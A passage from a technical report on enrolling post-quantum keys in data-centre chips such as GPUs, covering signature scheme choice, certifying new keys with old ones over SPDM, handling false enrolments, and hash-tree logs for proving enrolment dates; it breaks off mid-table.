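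The early stage must not simply pass the seed upwards. If it did, any later firmware that managed to start could use the key, and the exact-code binding would cover only the first stage. A better arrangement has the early stage do its signing before it hands over control:

1. It measures the next stage and derives a separate post-quantum key for it.
2. It signs a certificate for that key with the enrolled key and includes the measurement.
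3. It erases the enrolled key's seed and starts the next stage.

The later key signs the day-to-day attestation reports. Updating later firmware changes that key and its certificate but not the enrolled key. With ML-DSA-87, the extra key adds a signature and a public key to each chain, about 7 kilobytes in total. The enrolled key signs only once per start, so its signing can be slow.

Keys in higher layers are easier to add but less secure. Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy, in *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, added ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, a widely used attestation system. They put the key in a software TPM inside Arm TrustZone, a protected area of the processor. This separates the key from Linux, but the programs inside TrustZone aren't isolated from one another. The software TPM also starts only after the Linux kernel has initialised,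 so Vaccaro and colleagues had to change the kernel's measurement system to detect the TPM later than usual.

### Choosing a signature scheme

The main candidates are ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS. Vaccaro and colleagues list sizes for the first two, and Reddy lists sizes for examples of LMS and XMSS. All sizes are in bytes.

| Scheme | Public key | Private key | Signature | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
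| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,560, or a 32-byte seed | 2,420 | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 4,032, or a 32-byte seed | 3,309 | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,896, or a 32-byte seed | 4,627 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 64 | 7,856 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 128 | 29,792 | No practical limit |
| LMS, 15 levels | 48 | 44 | 1,620 | 32,768 |
| XMSS, 10 levels | 48 | 104 | 1,492 | 1,024 |

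LMS and XMSS have the smallest signatures but are dangerous for a device key. Each of their one-time keys is a set of secret values. To sign a message, the signer hashes each value a number of times that depends on the message, and the signature reveals the results. If the signer uses the same one-time key for two messages, an attacker can combine the revealed values to forge a signature on a third.

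The signer must therefore never lose count of the one-time keys it has used. This is hard for a chip that derives its key at every start, because each start restores the whole tree of one-time keys as if none had been used. The count would have to be stored in memory that nobody can reset, even an owner who restores an old copy of the flash. Each key can also make only a limited number of signatures. At one report an hour, the LMS key in the table would last less than four years and the XMSS key about six weeks. Reddy considers both schemes good for firmware signing, where the manufacturer makes few signatures and can track them by version.

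SLH-DSA doesn't require the chip to count its signatures, but signing is slow. To make one signature, SLH-DSA-128s rebuilds seven hash trees with 512 leaves each, and each leaf takes about 560 hashes, for a total of about two million. On a microcontroller like the one in *Zirah*, that could easily take half a minute in software. *Zirah* reports a median of 157 milliseconds for an ML-DSA-65 signature, even with extra protection against power analysis.

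ML-DSA signing takes a variable amount of time. The signer picks a random vector $y$, computes a challenge $c$ from the message, and forms the response $z = y + c s_1$. An unusually large $z$ could leak information about $s_1$, so the signer discards it and tries again. Reddy gives an average of 3.9 attempts for ML-DSA-87, with 99% of signatures finished within 16 attempts. The variation hardly matters for ordinary attestation, but it could matter for location checks that time a chip's reply. Each millisecond the verifier allows for slow signing lets the chip be up to 150 km further away.

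A signer also needs memory to hold the matrix and the private key's vectors. Reddy puts the total for a straightforward ML-DSA-87 signer at 79 KB or more. *Zirah* goes no higher than ML-DSA-65 because the masked key and work buffers for ML-DSA-87 wouldn't fit in one 64 KB memory block.

ML-DSA's size, speed and safety of use make it the natural choice for a chip's everyday key. Its weak point is its underlying mathematics, where researchers and AI systems made unusual progress in 2026.

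### New attacks on lattices

The most important result came from Anthropic on 30 November 2026: a quantum algorithm for module lattices, the family of structured lattices behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, gives the running time as roughly

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

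Here $n$ is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and $k$ is the rank, the number of polynomials in each lattice vector. If $k$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, this is much faster than expected. ML-DSA instead keeps $n = 256$ in all its versions and increases $k$ in the stronger ones.

The attack is therefore useless against ML-DSA as it stands. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break the smallest version. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, and NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

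Opinions differ more about what comes next. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, initially wrote that the structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later addition, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson wrote more cautiously that the effect may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve the attack's dependence on rank. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in the standards had fallen.

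Two other results from 2026 matter less. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) presented faster algorithms for ordinary computers that also cover ML-DSA's compressed public keys. They too apply to an idealised version whose polynomials grow without limit, and they don't weaken the actual parameter sets. In August, Daniel Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have threatened lattice-based cryptography generally. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three researchers soon proved that the algorithm could not work, even with a repaired analysis.

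Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that every round of NIST's post-quantum evaluation has eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. One candidate, SIKE, was broken in 2022 after years of study. ML-DSA has survived much more scrutiny than most, but a chip enrolled now may have to rely on it for ten or fifteen years.

CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, which for enrolment means ML-DSA-87 wherever it fits. A data-centre chip can easily handle the extra 2 kilobytes per signature, and the higher rank provides some margin against the new kind of attack.

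### Adding a reserve key

Ryan's advice to wait makes sense for a web server, whose operator can replace an ML-DSA key whenever the standards change. But after the closing date, an enrolled chip can't use its old key to authenticate a replacement. If ML-DSA then fails without warning, the chip can't use its new key either, and would have no way left to prove its identity.

A reserve key from another family protects against this. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) surveys which post-quantum assumptions would still hold if the dihedral coset problem became easy. SLH-DSA is the obvious choice for a reserve because it relies only on hash functions, which enrolment already depends on. Its slowness barely matters if the key signs once at enrolment and perhaps once more, years later, to certify a replacement.

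Keeping the old ECDSA key for a second signature would protect against a sudden flaw in ML-DSA only until quantum computers can forge ECDSA signatures, and the new keys are meant for use after that.

The reserve key adds little data. It needs a second label in the derivation, 32 bytes for an SLH-DSA-128s public key and 7,856 bytes for a signature proving that the chip holds the private key. This comes to less than 800 MB for 100,000 chips. The chip needs to regenerate the key only when it has to sign, not at every start. With exact-code binding, the firmware must include the SLH-DSA signing code from the beginning, because adding it later would change the secret.

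Enrolling both keys seems worthwhile for any chip that has room for the code and may need to prove its identity well into the 2030s, but is harder to justify for a chip that its owner will scrap in three years. The second key gives no protection against a bug that leaks the stage secret, since both keys' seeds come from that secret.

Verifiers must not treat the two keys as interchangeable. If either one is enough for an ordinary attestation, a forger needs to break only the weaker scheme. Requiring both every time is safe but slow. A simpler rule is to accept the SLH-DSA key only to certify a replacement key after verifiers have stopped trusting ML-DSA.

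### Two warnings from practice

The new key is supposed to stay on the chip, but the hardware can easily undermine this, as when a debugger copied an ML-DSA key from an early *Zirah* board. The builder released no logs of the extraction, so the evidence is one person's account, but the specifications explain why the key wasn't inside the board's secure chip. That chip's largest storage slot holds 416 bytes, while the full ML-DSA-65 key takes 4,032, and the chip can't do lattice arithmetic.

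The 32-byte seed would fit in the slot, but the ordinary microcontroller would still have to read it out to sign, and an attacker could steal it from the microcontroller. The same risk exists on any accelerator whose security hardware supports only elliptic curves. The security of the enrolled key therefore depends on which processor does the ML-DSA calculation and who can read its memory.

The processor can also leak the key through its power consumption. In an attack that the *Zirah* paper cites, Chen and colleagues recovered a secret ML-DSA coefficient with 99.99% confidence from 157 power recordings on a similar microcontroller. *Zirah* disguises the multiplications they targeted but leaves $y$ exposed. Since $z = y + c s_1$, and both $z$ and $c$ are public, anyone who learns $y$ can calculate $s_1$. These attacks require access to the hardware, which the owner has, and in export control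 the owner may be the suspect. Where side channels are a concern, Reddy recommends hedged signing, which mixes fresh randomness into every signature and makes attacks harder but not impossible.

The other warning, from Ahola and colleagues at Huawei, is that current device hardware doesn't readily support two cryptographic schemes side by side. Their repair scheme therefore splits a key between the user and the device. To do this, they modified ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based method for agreeing on a shared secret, to work with several secret keys. To repair a compromised device, the user starts it in an emergency mode and supplies their half of the key. The device then sets up an encrypted connection to the supplier and installs clean firmware.

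This can work even if an attacker has read everything on the device, whereas a key derived solely from a device secret would be compromised. But it depends on the user keeping their half safe and wanting the repair to succeed, which is a reasonable assumption for a phone. A GPU's owner, however, might want to hide its location, so a key that needs the owner's cooperation would be poor evidence, and the chip has to hold the whole key.

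## Certifying the new key with the old one

A new key is useful only if people can later tell which chip it belongs to. The old key supplies that link by signing an enrolment statement, and the new key signs the same statement to show that somebody holds its private half:

$$m = (\text{chip},\ \text{algorithm},\ pk_{\text{new}},\ \text{measurements},\ \text{challenge}),$$

$$\sigma_{\text{old}} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{old}}, m), \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{new}}, m).$$

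Here $pk$ is a public key and $sk$ is a private key. The challenge is a random number from the enroller, the person or program that runs the exchange. Each part of the message stops a different attack. No standard appears to define exactly this message, but several define most of its parts.

| Part | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Chip identifier (serial number and hash of the old certificate) | Filing one chip's new key under another chip's name |
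| Algorithm and parameter set | Getting a verifier to read the key under a weaker scheme |
| New public key | Swapping in a different key on the way to the enroller |
| Firmware measurements | Enrolling from debug firmware, or from a version with a known leak |
| Fresh challenge | Replaying a statement from an earlier time or an earlier owner |
| Old key's signature | Enrolling a chip that doesn't exist |
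| New key's signature | Claiming a key that one does not hold |

The new key's signature is needed even though the old key has already certified the new one. Without it, an attacker could register another chip's public key under their own chip's name and pass off that chip's reports as their own. The signature also catches accidental faults, such as a bug that garbles the public key. Without that check, the chip could enrol a key it can't use, and the owner might find out only after the closing date.

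The old and new keys should sign the same bytes. If the new key signed only the challenge, an attacker could get that signature from another chip through an ordinary attestation request and attach it to a false statement. When the signature also covers the chip identifier, the other chip would have to sign a statement containing an identifier that isn't its own, which genuine firmware refuses to do. Even a correct signature from the new key proves only that someone holds the private key, which could be stored on a laptop. The evidence that the key is inside a chip comes from the old key and the measurements.

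On many chips the factory identity key can't sign the statement directly. Caliptra, for example, reserves that key for the boot ROM. The attestation key at the end of the certificate chain signs instead, so the enroller has to keep the whole chain with the statement.

The statement is small. For an H100 with a new ML-DSA-87 key and an SLH-DSA-128s key in reserve, the two public keys and three signatures take about 15 KB. If each of the 64 measurement records is a 48-byte hash, they add 3 KB.

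### Carrying the statement over SPDM

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard through which a computer asks its components for certificates and signed measurements. The version in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and it already has commands for making a key and installing a certificate:

1. `GET_KEY_PAIR_INFO` asks the chip about a key pair, including which algorithms it supports and whether the chip can generate it on request.
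2. `SET_KEY_PAIR_INFO` selects ML-DSA-87. A second call tells the chip to generate the key pair, and a third links it to a certificate slot.
3. `GET_CSR` returns a certificate signing request (CSR), which contains the new public key and a signature by the new private key.
4. A certificate authority, an organisation that signs certificates, checks the request and issues one.
5. `SET_CERTIFICATE` writes the certificate chain into the slot.

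A device can keep its old certificate alongside the new one. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), each signature algorithm gets its own bank of up to eight certificate slots. Slot 0 normally holds the maker's certificate, and DMTF recommends writing to it only in a trusted place such as a factory. In the field, the enroller has to use one of the other slots and send the certificate through an encrypted session.

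These commands don't use the old key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, points out in a draft specification that only the new key signs an SPDM request, so the request doesn't show which device it came from. An attacker could generate a key on a laptop and send a valid CSR. SPDM 1.4 can't negotiate a classical and a post-quantum signature together to fix this, because each connection uses only one or the other.

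The draft adds a command, `GET_ENVELOPE_SIGNED_CSR`. The enroller sends a 32-byte challenge and chooses which of the chip's existing certificate chains will authenticate the request. The chip then puts the CSR and the challenge into a token and signs it with its attestation key. The token also lists the inputs used to derive the new key, such as owner-programmed fuses, the first updatable firmware or later firmware. The enroller can then tell whether the key depends on the chip's firmware, which is otherwise hard to find out.

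This comes close to the enrolment statement but differs in three ways:

- The challenge is in the outer token, so the new key doesn't automatically sign it. The enroller can probably solve this by also sending the challenge as an attribute for the CSR, which SPDM allows.
- The measurements are in the attestation key's certificates, and the token's signature doesn't cover the attached chain. Each certificate has its own signature, but a quantum computer could later forge those. The enroller should therefore archive the token and the chain together.
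- Some devices can't make a CSR for certain keys, so the draft lets them fill the signature field with zeroes. An enroller should refuse this for a new key, because the zeroes don't prove that anybody holds it.

Several sections of the draft are still marked "TODO". It builds on SPDM 1.3, which lacks post-quantum signatures. The token treats the CSR as a plain string of bytes, so an ECDSA-signed token could apparently carry an ML-DSA request, but somebody still has to specify and test this. The contributors include engineers from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Broadcom, which suggests that the main chip makers know about the gap.

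CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* shows how the exchange would work on a Caliptra device. The owner first checks the chip through the maker's slot, then asks it for an envelope-signed certificate request with a fresh challenge. The owner's certificate authority issues a certificate, the owner installs it in slot 2, and the chip uses that slot for later attestations. However, the firmware offers only three key pairs, and a requester can't add or change any, so post-quantum enrolment would need firmware with a fourth pair.

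The chip also has to check who may install a certificate. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker could otherwise install a malicious certificate, fill the slots to lock out the real owner, or write so often that the flash memory wears out. Caliptra uses a separate DMTF (2025) specification to check permission for writing certificates, but not for requesting a CSR. A valid CSR therefore shows that the chip took part, but not that its owner wanted to enrol it.

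### Other ways to link the keys

The chip can also use the old key to sign an ordinary certificate for the new one. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) defines a certificate extension that carries firmware measurements, so one certificate can cover both the new public key and the firmware. Caliptra already builds its certificate chain this way. But a certificate issued during start-up contains no challenge and no signature by the new key, so the enroller would have to send a challenge afterwards and have the chip sign it, together with the certificate's hash, using the new key.

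An existing internet standard looks suitable, except that the old key does not sign the new public key. *Related Certificates for Use in Multiple Authentications within a Protocol* (Becker, Guthrie and Jenkins, 2025) describes how the holder of a classical certificate can request a related post-quantum one. The new certificate contains a hash of the old one, and the old key signs part of the request. That part contains only the old certificate's issuer and serial number and the time of the request.

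Someone who intercepts such a request could therefore copy the old key's signature into a request for a different key, as long as the authority still accepts the time as recent. A secure connection to the authority would prevent this, but a verifier in 2040 would still see a signature from the old key that doesn't mention the new one, and would have to trust the authority that the two are linked. Becker and colleagues designed the method for live connections that use both certificates, where this weakness matters less.

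IETF's draft *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2026) puts attestation evidence inside the certificate request, whereas the Open Compute Project puts the request inside the evidence. The draft leaves the format of the evidence open, so the enroller should require the evidence to include the new public key or its hash. Otherwise, the old key's signature would again not cover the key it is supposed to certify.

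Of these methods, the envelope-signed request is the best starting point, because the old key signs both the new key and the challenge.

### Who issues the new certificate

The certificate authority should check the old chain against its own copy of the maker's root certificate, verify both signatures, compare the measurements with the reference values and confirm that the challenge is the one it sent. It then uses its own post-quantum key to sign a certificate for the new key. If it signed with ECDSA instead, the new certificate would be as easy to forge as the old one.

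SLH-DSA suits the authority's root key because a flaw in ML-DSA would then compromise the chips' everyday keys but not the fleet's certificates.

Either the maker or the owner can be the authority. The Open Compute Project gives several reasons for owners to issue their own certificates. An owner with chips from five makers can check them all against one root, and a later theft of a maker's signing key doesn't affect chips the owner has already certified. The owner relies on the maker's certificates only when issuing its own. The same reasoning applies to post-quantum enrolment, where the threat is a quantum computer rather than a stolen signing key.

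An owner can inspect the chip, look up its delivery and connect to it directly, while a maker sees only messages from the internet. But the maker knows which chips it built and which old public key belongs to each. It can reject a request for a chip it never built, even if the request is validly signed with a stolen provisioner key. Customers already rely on the maker but may not trust the operator.

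If a maker kept a secret shared with its chips in the field, it could check an enrolment without relying on the old key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a comparable factory process, in which the chip sends its first certificate request with an HMAC and the maker's signing hardware checks the HMAC before endorsing the request. The maker would have to guard the secrets carefully, because anyone who stole them could get a fake enrolment past the check.

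Owner-run enrolment is enough for a company's internal use, but it is weak on its own for export control because the owner may be the party under suspicion. One chip can support both maker-run and owner-run enrolment. OpenTitan lets both the maker's identity key and the owner's authority endorse the same owner key, and Caliptra has separate slots for the maker, the owner and a tenant who rents the device. The best arrangement for outside verifiers is probably a certificate from the maker, supported by the owner's delivery and inspection records.

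### The Caliptra precedent

The closest documented precedent for enrolment is the way an owner takes in a new Caliptra chip. The chip arrives with a factory identity called IDevID (initial device identity). CHIPS Alliance wants owners to depend on it as little as possible, because nobody can replace it if it leaks. The chip therefore has a second identity, LDevID (local device identity), which the owner can renew:

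1. The owner has the chip burn new secret values, called field entropy, into one or both of two 16-byte fuse slots.
2. After a reset, the chip derives a fresh LDevID from its device secret and the new fuse values. The IDevID key certifies it.
3. The owner checks that certificate along with other evidence and registers the LDevID.
4. From then on, the owner checks the chip's other keys against the registered LDevID. The owner no longer lets IDevID vouch for a different one unless the chip goes through the whole intake process again.

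The scheme protects against an attacker who copied the device secret before delivery. That attacker can compute the IDevID key but not the new LDevID, which also depends on the fuses. Without the rule in step 4, however, the attacker could make up an LDevID, certify it with the stolen IDevID key and present it as the chip's latest identity.

Post-quantum enrolment needs the same rule, because a quantum attacker's easiest move is to forge the old key's signature on a replacement key. Once a chip has enrolled a new key, verifiers should refuse any other new key certified only by the old one. A legitimate replacement needs the enrolled key's signature or a fresh inspection. The rule applies as soon as a chip enrols, while the closing date covers chips that never enrolled.

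CHIPS Alliance also says that the factory identity "cannot be the only signal" when an owner registers an LDevID. It assumes that an attacker may already have the device secret by then and could send a valid IDevID signature. The owner's process has to withstand remote attempts to register a forged LDevID. This assumption is stricter than enrolment needs while old signatures are still safe. But a thief needs only one chip's key to attack that chip, and the date when forgery becomes possible could pass in secret, so adopting the requirement is still sensible.

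The procedure carries over better than the key does, because LDevID in Caliptra 1.0 is itself an elliptic-curve key.

Field entropy can still help with post-quantum enrolment, because it feeds into every firmware secret on the chip. As with the LMS fuse, the owner should burn the field entropy fuses before enrolling. It is better to fill both slots, because one slot provides only 128 bits against an attacker who already has the device secret, which is too few against Grover's algorithm. Two slots provide 256 bits but leave none for the next owner. CHIPS Alliance expects second-hand buyers will often find the slots full. Those buyers can still enrol a post-quantum key, because enrolment needs no new fuses.

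### False enrolments

Anyone who steals an old private key can enrol a key that no chip holds. The thief generates a new key on a laptop, copies a list of genuine measurements, answers the enroller's challenge and signs the statement with both keys, and every signature is valid. Researchers have physically extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, so enrollers have to allow for this even before quantum computers arrive.

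An attacker who sits between the chip and the enroller but lacks the old key can do less than one who has it. Such an attacker cannot change the new public key without invalidating the signature made with the old key, but could forward the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. The enroller would then record that chip in the wrong place.

The old certificate may also name the wrong key. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone doesn't stop an attacker in the supply chain from sending the maker's certificate authority the attacker's own key instead of the chip's. The real chip would then fail an ordinary attestation, because its key wouldn't match the one in the certificate. Testing each chip on arrival should reveal the problem, unless the attacker has hidden a device on the board that responds in the chip's place.

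On-site inspection is the strongest check. A technician cuts the server's outside connections, resets the chip, connects a trusted laptop and asks for a signature by the new key on a fresh challenge. If the answer matches the enrolled key, the key is at least in that server. Inspecting every chip in a large fleet would be slow, but a random sample may be enough. If a fraction $f$ of enrolments is false, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ is about

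$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of enrolments are false, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 in 100,000 are false, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect large-scale cheating but unlikely to catch an attacker who targets a few chips.

Inventory matching is cheaper. The enroller compares each serial number and old public key with the maker's production list, then with the owner's purchase and delivery records. This catches requests for chips that don't exist or belong to someone else, but not a thief who impersonates a real chip in the right building.

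A limit of one enrolment per chip protects the chips that enrol early, because later attempts fail. But a thief can enrol first and lock out the real chip. Registries should therefore raise an alarm at the second attempt instead of silently rejecting it. They should count attempts by the old public key as well as the serial number, so that writing the serial number differently doesn't hide a duplicate.

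The alarm depends on the real chip also trying to enrol. A GPU that has failed, sits in a warehouse or went to a recycler won't do that, so a thief can enrol with its old key without triggering the alarm. Owners should enrol spare chips too, and tell the registry to close the identities of chips they scrap.

Cloned chips can also avoid setting off the alarm. CHIPS Alliance advises makers to ask whether someone in the factory could put the same device secret into several chips. If those chips derive their new keys from that secret and run the same firmware, they produce the same new key, and their enrollments look like one chip enrolling repeatedly. Random key generation or different field entropy in each chip would give the clones different keys and set off the alarm.

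### Two enrolments for one serial number

Suppose a registry accepts a statement enrolling new key A for GPU 4471 in March 2028. In May it receives a second statement with the same serial number and old certificate, but with new key B. All the signatures are valid, both sets of measurements match genuine firmware, and each statement contains the right challenge.

Cryptography can't show which key is genuine, because the old key's signatures on both statements are equally valid. Trusting the later statement would mean accepting the thief's key if the thief enrolled after the real chip, and trusting the earlier one would mean accepting it if the thief enrolled first. The keys could also both belong to the real chip, since with exact-code binding, a firmware update between March and May would have given it a new key. The chip should have used key A to approve key B, but the owner may have installed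 the update without knowing that.

The registry should suspend both keys and ask for an inspection. The technician finds GPU 4471, disconnects the server from outside networks and has the chip sign a fresh challenge. If it signs with key B, the technician can also reinstall the March firmware, provided the chip allows older versions. The Open Compute Project notes that a certificate that a firmware change has broken works again once the device returns to the earlier firmware. If this chip did derive key A, it should derive the same key again under the March firmware.

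| Result of the inspection | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The chip signs with A | Someone else has the old key and made B | Restore A, reject B and check other chips from the same source |
| The chip signs with B, and A returns with the March firmware | An update changed the key | Replace A with B |
| The chip signs with B, and A does not return | A was false, or the chip generated A at random and lost it | Accept B because of the inspection, and treat the old key as stolen |
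| The chip signs with neither, or nobody can find it | Both may be false, or the technician has the wrong chip | Accept neither |

If the technician can't install the March firmware, the second and third cases look the same. The registry can still accept B, but it should treat the old key as leaked.

The registry should also keep the rejected statement. If other chips from the same delivery also have duplicate statements, their old keys may have leaked together, and investigators will want to know which false enrolment came first.

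## Recording enrolments so that their date can be proved

After the forgery date, an attacker can backdate a false enrolment and forge any RSA or ECDSA signature meant to confirm its date.

Proof of the date therefore has to rely on something quantum computers cannot break, and a hash is enough. Suppose a newspaper printed the SHA-256 hash of an enrolment statement in March 2028. The statement must have existed by then, because nobody in 2040 can write a new statement to match a hash that is already in print. The hash does not prove that the statement is true, since a false enrolment from 2028 would pass the same test.

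No newspaper will print a hash for every chip, so a log operator uses a hash tree to condense millions of them into one.

### How a hash tree works

Take four enrolment statements, $e_1$ to $e_4$. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains:

$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, e_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$

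$$r_4 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The 0 and 1 at the front prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a statement. The final hash $r_4$ and the number of entries together form the tree head. Changing one character of $e_3$ changes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then $r_4$.

An inclusion proof shows that a statement is in the tree without revealing the other statements. For $e_3$ it consists of $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes $e_3$ to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks that the result is $r_4$. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof.

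To put a forged statement in third place, an attacker in 2040 must make the calculation end at the same $r_4$. Somewhere on the way up, two different inputs would have to give the same hash, which a good hash function prevents. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) uses this argument for audit logs in which each hash covers the next record and the previous hash. If two such logs have the same length and final hash but different records, then at the last place where they differ, two different inputs have the same hash.

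A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Before $e_4$ arrived, the tree head was $r_3 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_3)$. The operator supplies $h_{12}$, $h_3$ and $h_4$, and the verifier recomputes $r_3$ and $r_4$ from them. Both calculations use the same $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, so the first three entries can't have changed.

An inclusion proof against a tree head from 2030 shows only that the enrolment was logged by 2030, but a consistency proof can establish an earlier date. Suppose the log had six million entries in March 2028 and the enrolment is entry number five million. If a consistency proof shows that the 2030 tree only adds entries to the end of the March 2028 tree, the enrolment must already have been in the earlier tree.

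### The weak point is the signature on the tree head

The verifier still has to know which tree head is genuine and how old it is, so log operators normally sign each one. Independent witnesses check that the log has only grown, then add their own signatures.

If the log and its witnesses sign tree heads with RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker with a quantum computer can build a second tree that contains a backdated enrolment, sign its head with the log's key, and add every witness signature the verifier expects. The second tree's hashes are also correct, so a verifier who didn't save a tree head in 2028 can't tell the two trees apart.

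An attacker can also use forged tree heads to discredit an honest log. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* describes how someone could sign a head that contradicts the real one. Users would conclude that the operator had rewritten the log, and would stop trusting genuine entries too.

The hash tree is still worth having, because it reduces the task from dating millions of statements to dating one 32-byte hash.

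### Three ways to date a tree head

**Post-quantum signatures.** The log and its witnesses can sign with a scheme that quantum computers can't break. The community specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines witness signatures with Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44, and recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems. The witness signs the tree head together with the current time to attest that this was the largest consistent version of the log it had seen by then.

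In the ML-DSA-44 format, a witness may set the time to zero when it isn't stating that the tree is the latest one. A signature without a time proves no date, so an enroller should check that the time is non-zero before filing the proof. The format also leaves out any extra lines that the operator attaches to the tree head, so the witness's signature doesn't protect a date written there.

ML-DSA-44 is also the smallest version of ML-DSA, the scheme that most chips would use for their new keys. If somebody breaks ML-DSA, the record and the key it protects could fail together. A log can avoid this with little extra computation by also signing some tree heads with SLH-DSA. Kao gives a speed of about five SLH-DSA-128s signatures per second on one processor core, which is far too slow for a system that signs thousands of records a second but more than enough for one tree head a day. The cosignature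 specification has no SLH-DSA format, so the operator would have to publish that signature separately.

Witnesses protect against an operator using its own key to backdate a tree head, which no signature scheme can prevent. If a verifier requires signatures from $k$ out of $n$ witnesses, two conflicting tree heads can both pass only if at least $2k - n$ witnesses sign both. If it requires five out of seven, at least three would have to cheat or lose their keys.

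**Wide publication.** A tree head needs no signature if thousands of people already have a copy. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps with hashes in 1991, and from 1995 their company Surety published a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would also have to replace the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

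This method still works if any signature scheme fails or any key is stolen, but it is slow, and a program in 2040 can't easily look up an old newspaper. Organisations that expect to check chips later can solve this by keeping their own copies of the tree heads. One hash a day comes to less than 12 KB a year. An export-control agency that did this from 2027 would have its own evidence of the enrolment dates and wouldn't need to trust anybody's old signature.

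The record keeper can also renew timestamps periodically, each time before the signature scheme behind the current one fails. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, defines a format for this. Suppose a log signs a tree head with ML-DSA in 2028, and by 2034 cryptographers have begun to doubt ML-DSA. The record keeper then obtains an SLH-DSA timestamp that covers both the tree head and its ML-DSA signature. A verifier in 2045 can still trust the 2028 date, because the SLH-DSA timestamp shows that the ML-DSA signature existed in 2034, when nobody could yet forge one.

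When a hash function is weakening, the record keeper has to hash the original statements again with a stronger function, so somebody must have kept the full statements. A new timestamp on the old tree head would only preserve a hash that no longer identifies one set of statements.

Renewal can protect records in logs that still use classical signatures. Kao compares signing every old record again with a post-quantum key to building a hash tree over a batch of records and signing only the root. At Kao's figure of 3,000 ML-DSA-87 signatures a second, signing ten million records one by one would take one core about an hour and add 46 GB of signatures. With SLH-DSA-128s it would take 23 days. Signing a single root takes a fraction of a second with either scheme.

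Kao assumes that nobody has altered the old log before it is renewed and that whoever renews it is honest. The log therefore has to be renewed before quantum computers can forge its signatures, and that date may pass in secret. An owner who enrols chips today with a classical log should get a post-quantum timestamp on the tree head within days rather than wait for news of a quantum computer.

For most fleets, I would use post-quantum witness signatures day to day and also have several outside organisations save the tree heads. The saved copies cost almost nothing and are the only protection if the signatures fail without warning.

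### How far logs had moved by late 2026

The software for a post-quantum log already exists. According to Transparency.dev, the TrustFabric team has added ML-DSA to Tessera, its library for building logs, and to its witness software. Some logs built with Tessera now publish tree heads signed with ML-DSA by both the log and witnesses.

Those witnesses are still "staging" systems, which operators normally use for testing before they launch a production service. An enroller who wants a date to be provable in 2040 should ask how long each witness intends to keep its key and who will keep a record of the matching public key. Transparency.dev plans to phase out signatures other than ML-DSA eventually, and reports that Google, Cloudflare and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt are all targeting 2029 for their wider move to post-quantum cryptography.

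Sigstore, a service that many open-source projects use to sign software, was further behind. In *Simplicity through Transparency*, a talk at an industry conference in autumn 2026, Blauzvern still presented Sigstore's migration as a design. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* proposes that the service's log sign each tree head with both ECDSA and ML-DSA-87. A verifier who relies on the log to date an enrolment must require a valid ML-DSA signature, because quantum computers will be able to forge the ECDSA one.

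These logs may spread more because of websites than because of chips. An ML-DSA signature is so large that attaching several to every website certificate would slow down connections, so browser and certificate companies are working on Merkle Tree Certificates. The certificate authority puts a batch of certificates in a hash tree and signs only the tree head. A browser that already has the tree head needs only an inclusion proof from the website.

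An authority that certifies enrolled chips could work the same way. Each certificate would be created as a log entry, so the authority couldn't issue one without recording it. TrustFabric planned to have the first production-ready version of its software for this by late 2026.

### The size of a log for 10 million chips

Even a log that covers 10 million chips needs little storage. The last row of the table uses the previous section's estimate for an H100 with a reserve key: 15 KB for the keys and signatures and 3 KB for the measurements.

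| What the record keeper stores | Per chip | For 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the statement | 32 bytes | 320 MB |
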